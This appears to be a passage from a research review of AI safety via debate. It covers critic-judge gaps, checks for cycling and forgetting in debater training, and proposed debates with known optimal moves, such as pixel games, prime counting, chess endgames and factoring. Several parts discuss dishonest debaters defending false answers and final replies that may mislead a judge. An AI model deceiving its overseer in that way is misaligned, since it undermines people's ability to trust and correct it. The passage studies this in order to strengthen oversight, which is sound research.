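Elasky and colleagues studied another gap, between the critic's and the judge's ability to recognise wrong answers. They tested five pairs of untrained models on programming tasks and visual puzzles with known answers. Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic and judge were about equally good. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the study measures one kind of playing error directly. The critic decides whether to support or oppose an answer before arguing, and the researchers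 can check that decision with a test program or answer key.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that people also judge debates differently from models. Its debaters had to defend an assigned statement for three rounds and could not concede, so the experiment tests how judges respond to a debate but not whether debaters would choose the truth.

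### Cycles and forgetting

Irving and colleagues feared a cycle in which honest debaters forget how to refute lies, and debaters then start lying again. One remedy is to keep earlier versions of the debaters as opponents. The first AlphaGo program trained this way, but later versions did not need to.

Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by matching each version of Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. They did this because the win rate between current versions could stay the same while both players kept changing strategy. Alice seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training and Bob after about 25%. After that, the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear sign of cycling.

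The design of this game made forgetting less likely. Bob got more reward by attacking every solution, so Bob never stopped practicing, and about a quarter of Alice's answers were still wrong at the peak, so Bob still had real mistakes to practice on. Bob did lose the habit of conceding, which was common early in training but later became rare, even when the instructions said to confirm correct solutions.

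The test paired opponents whose versions were at most 5% of the training run apart, so it cannot show whether the final Bob would still catch the mistakes of a much earlier Alice. A plateau is also weak evidence of optimal play, because both sides may share a blind spot, like KataGo's blind spot for ring-shaped groups of stones.

### Debates with a known answer at every turn

No debate task of practical interest has a tablebase. In the story debates, the idea of a value-changing error is also hard to apply, because both debaters write at the same time. Optimal play in such a game may require random choices, so a perfect player can sometimes lose. But researchers could build simpler debates where they know the best move at every turn.

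The four-pixel digit game is one candidate for comparing trained debaters with optimal play. If an image has 150 pixels with ink, there are about 20 million possible sets of four. A computer could show every set to the judge and work backwards from the verdicts. This would show which images the honest debater could have won, and how often a search or a trained debater loses on those images.

Prime counting would test longer arguments. For ranges small enough to count exactly, a program could check every number Alice gives and every half that Bob disputes. Researchers could then enlarge the range until the debaters start making errors. They could measure error rates separately for the honest and dishonest sides and check whether those rates predict how often the verdict is correct. A simple program could judge the debates without mistakes.

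Chess endgames offer positions of known difficulty. One language model could claim that White wins and another that Black can draw, and they could play on to decide which is right. A tablebase would show whether each move was correct. Training the models on some endings and testing them on others would show whether they had learned a general method or just familiar positions.

The factoring debate could test what happens when nobody can find the right move. If researchers choose the secret primes, they can tell whether the honest debater disputes the correct range in each round. They could also check whether it admits to guessing.

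Poor results on these tasks would be more informative than good ones, because the debaters would have failed even with clear rules and a reliable judge. Good results would not prove that the same debaters can handle a disputed research plan.

For ordinary questions, researchers can still find some errors in the last turn. If the honest debater speaks last and loses, researchers can generate other final replies to the same transcript and show each one to the judge. If one of them wins reliably, the original reply was a value-changing error under that judge's standards. Researchers also need to read the winning reply, because it may have misled the judge. If a thousand replies all lose, the position may already have been lost, or there may be a winning reply that is very hard to find.

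This check would make attacks on a fixed debater easier to interpret. On questions with known answers, researchers could train a new opponent and collect the debates it wins with a false answer. They could then try other final replies for the fixed debater, which would identify some debates where it missed a refutation. The rest would need closer study, since the judge might have rejected every refutation, or the debater might have made its mistake several turns earlier.
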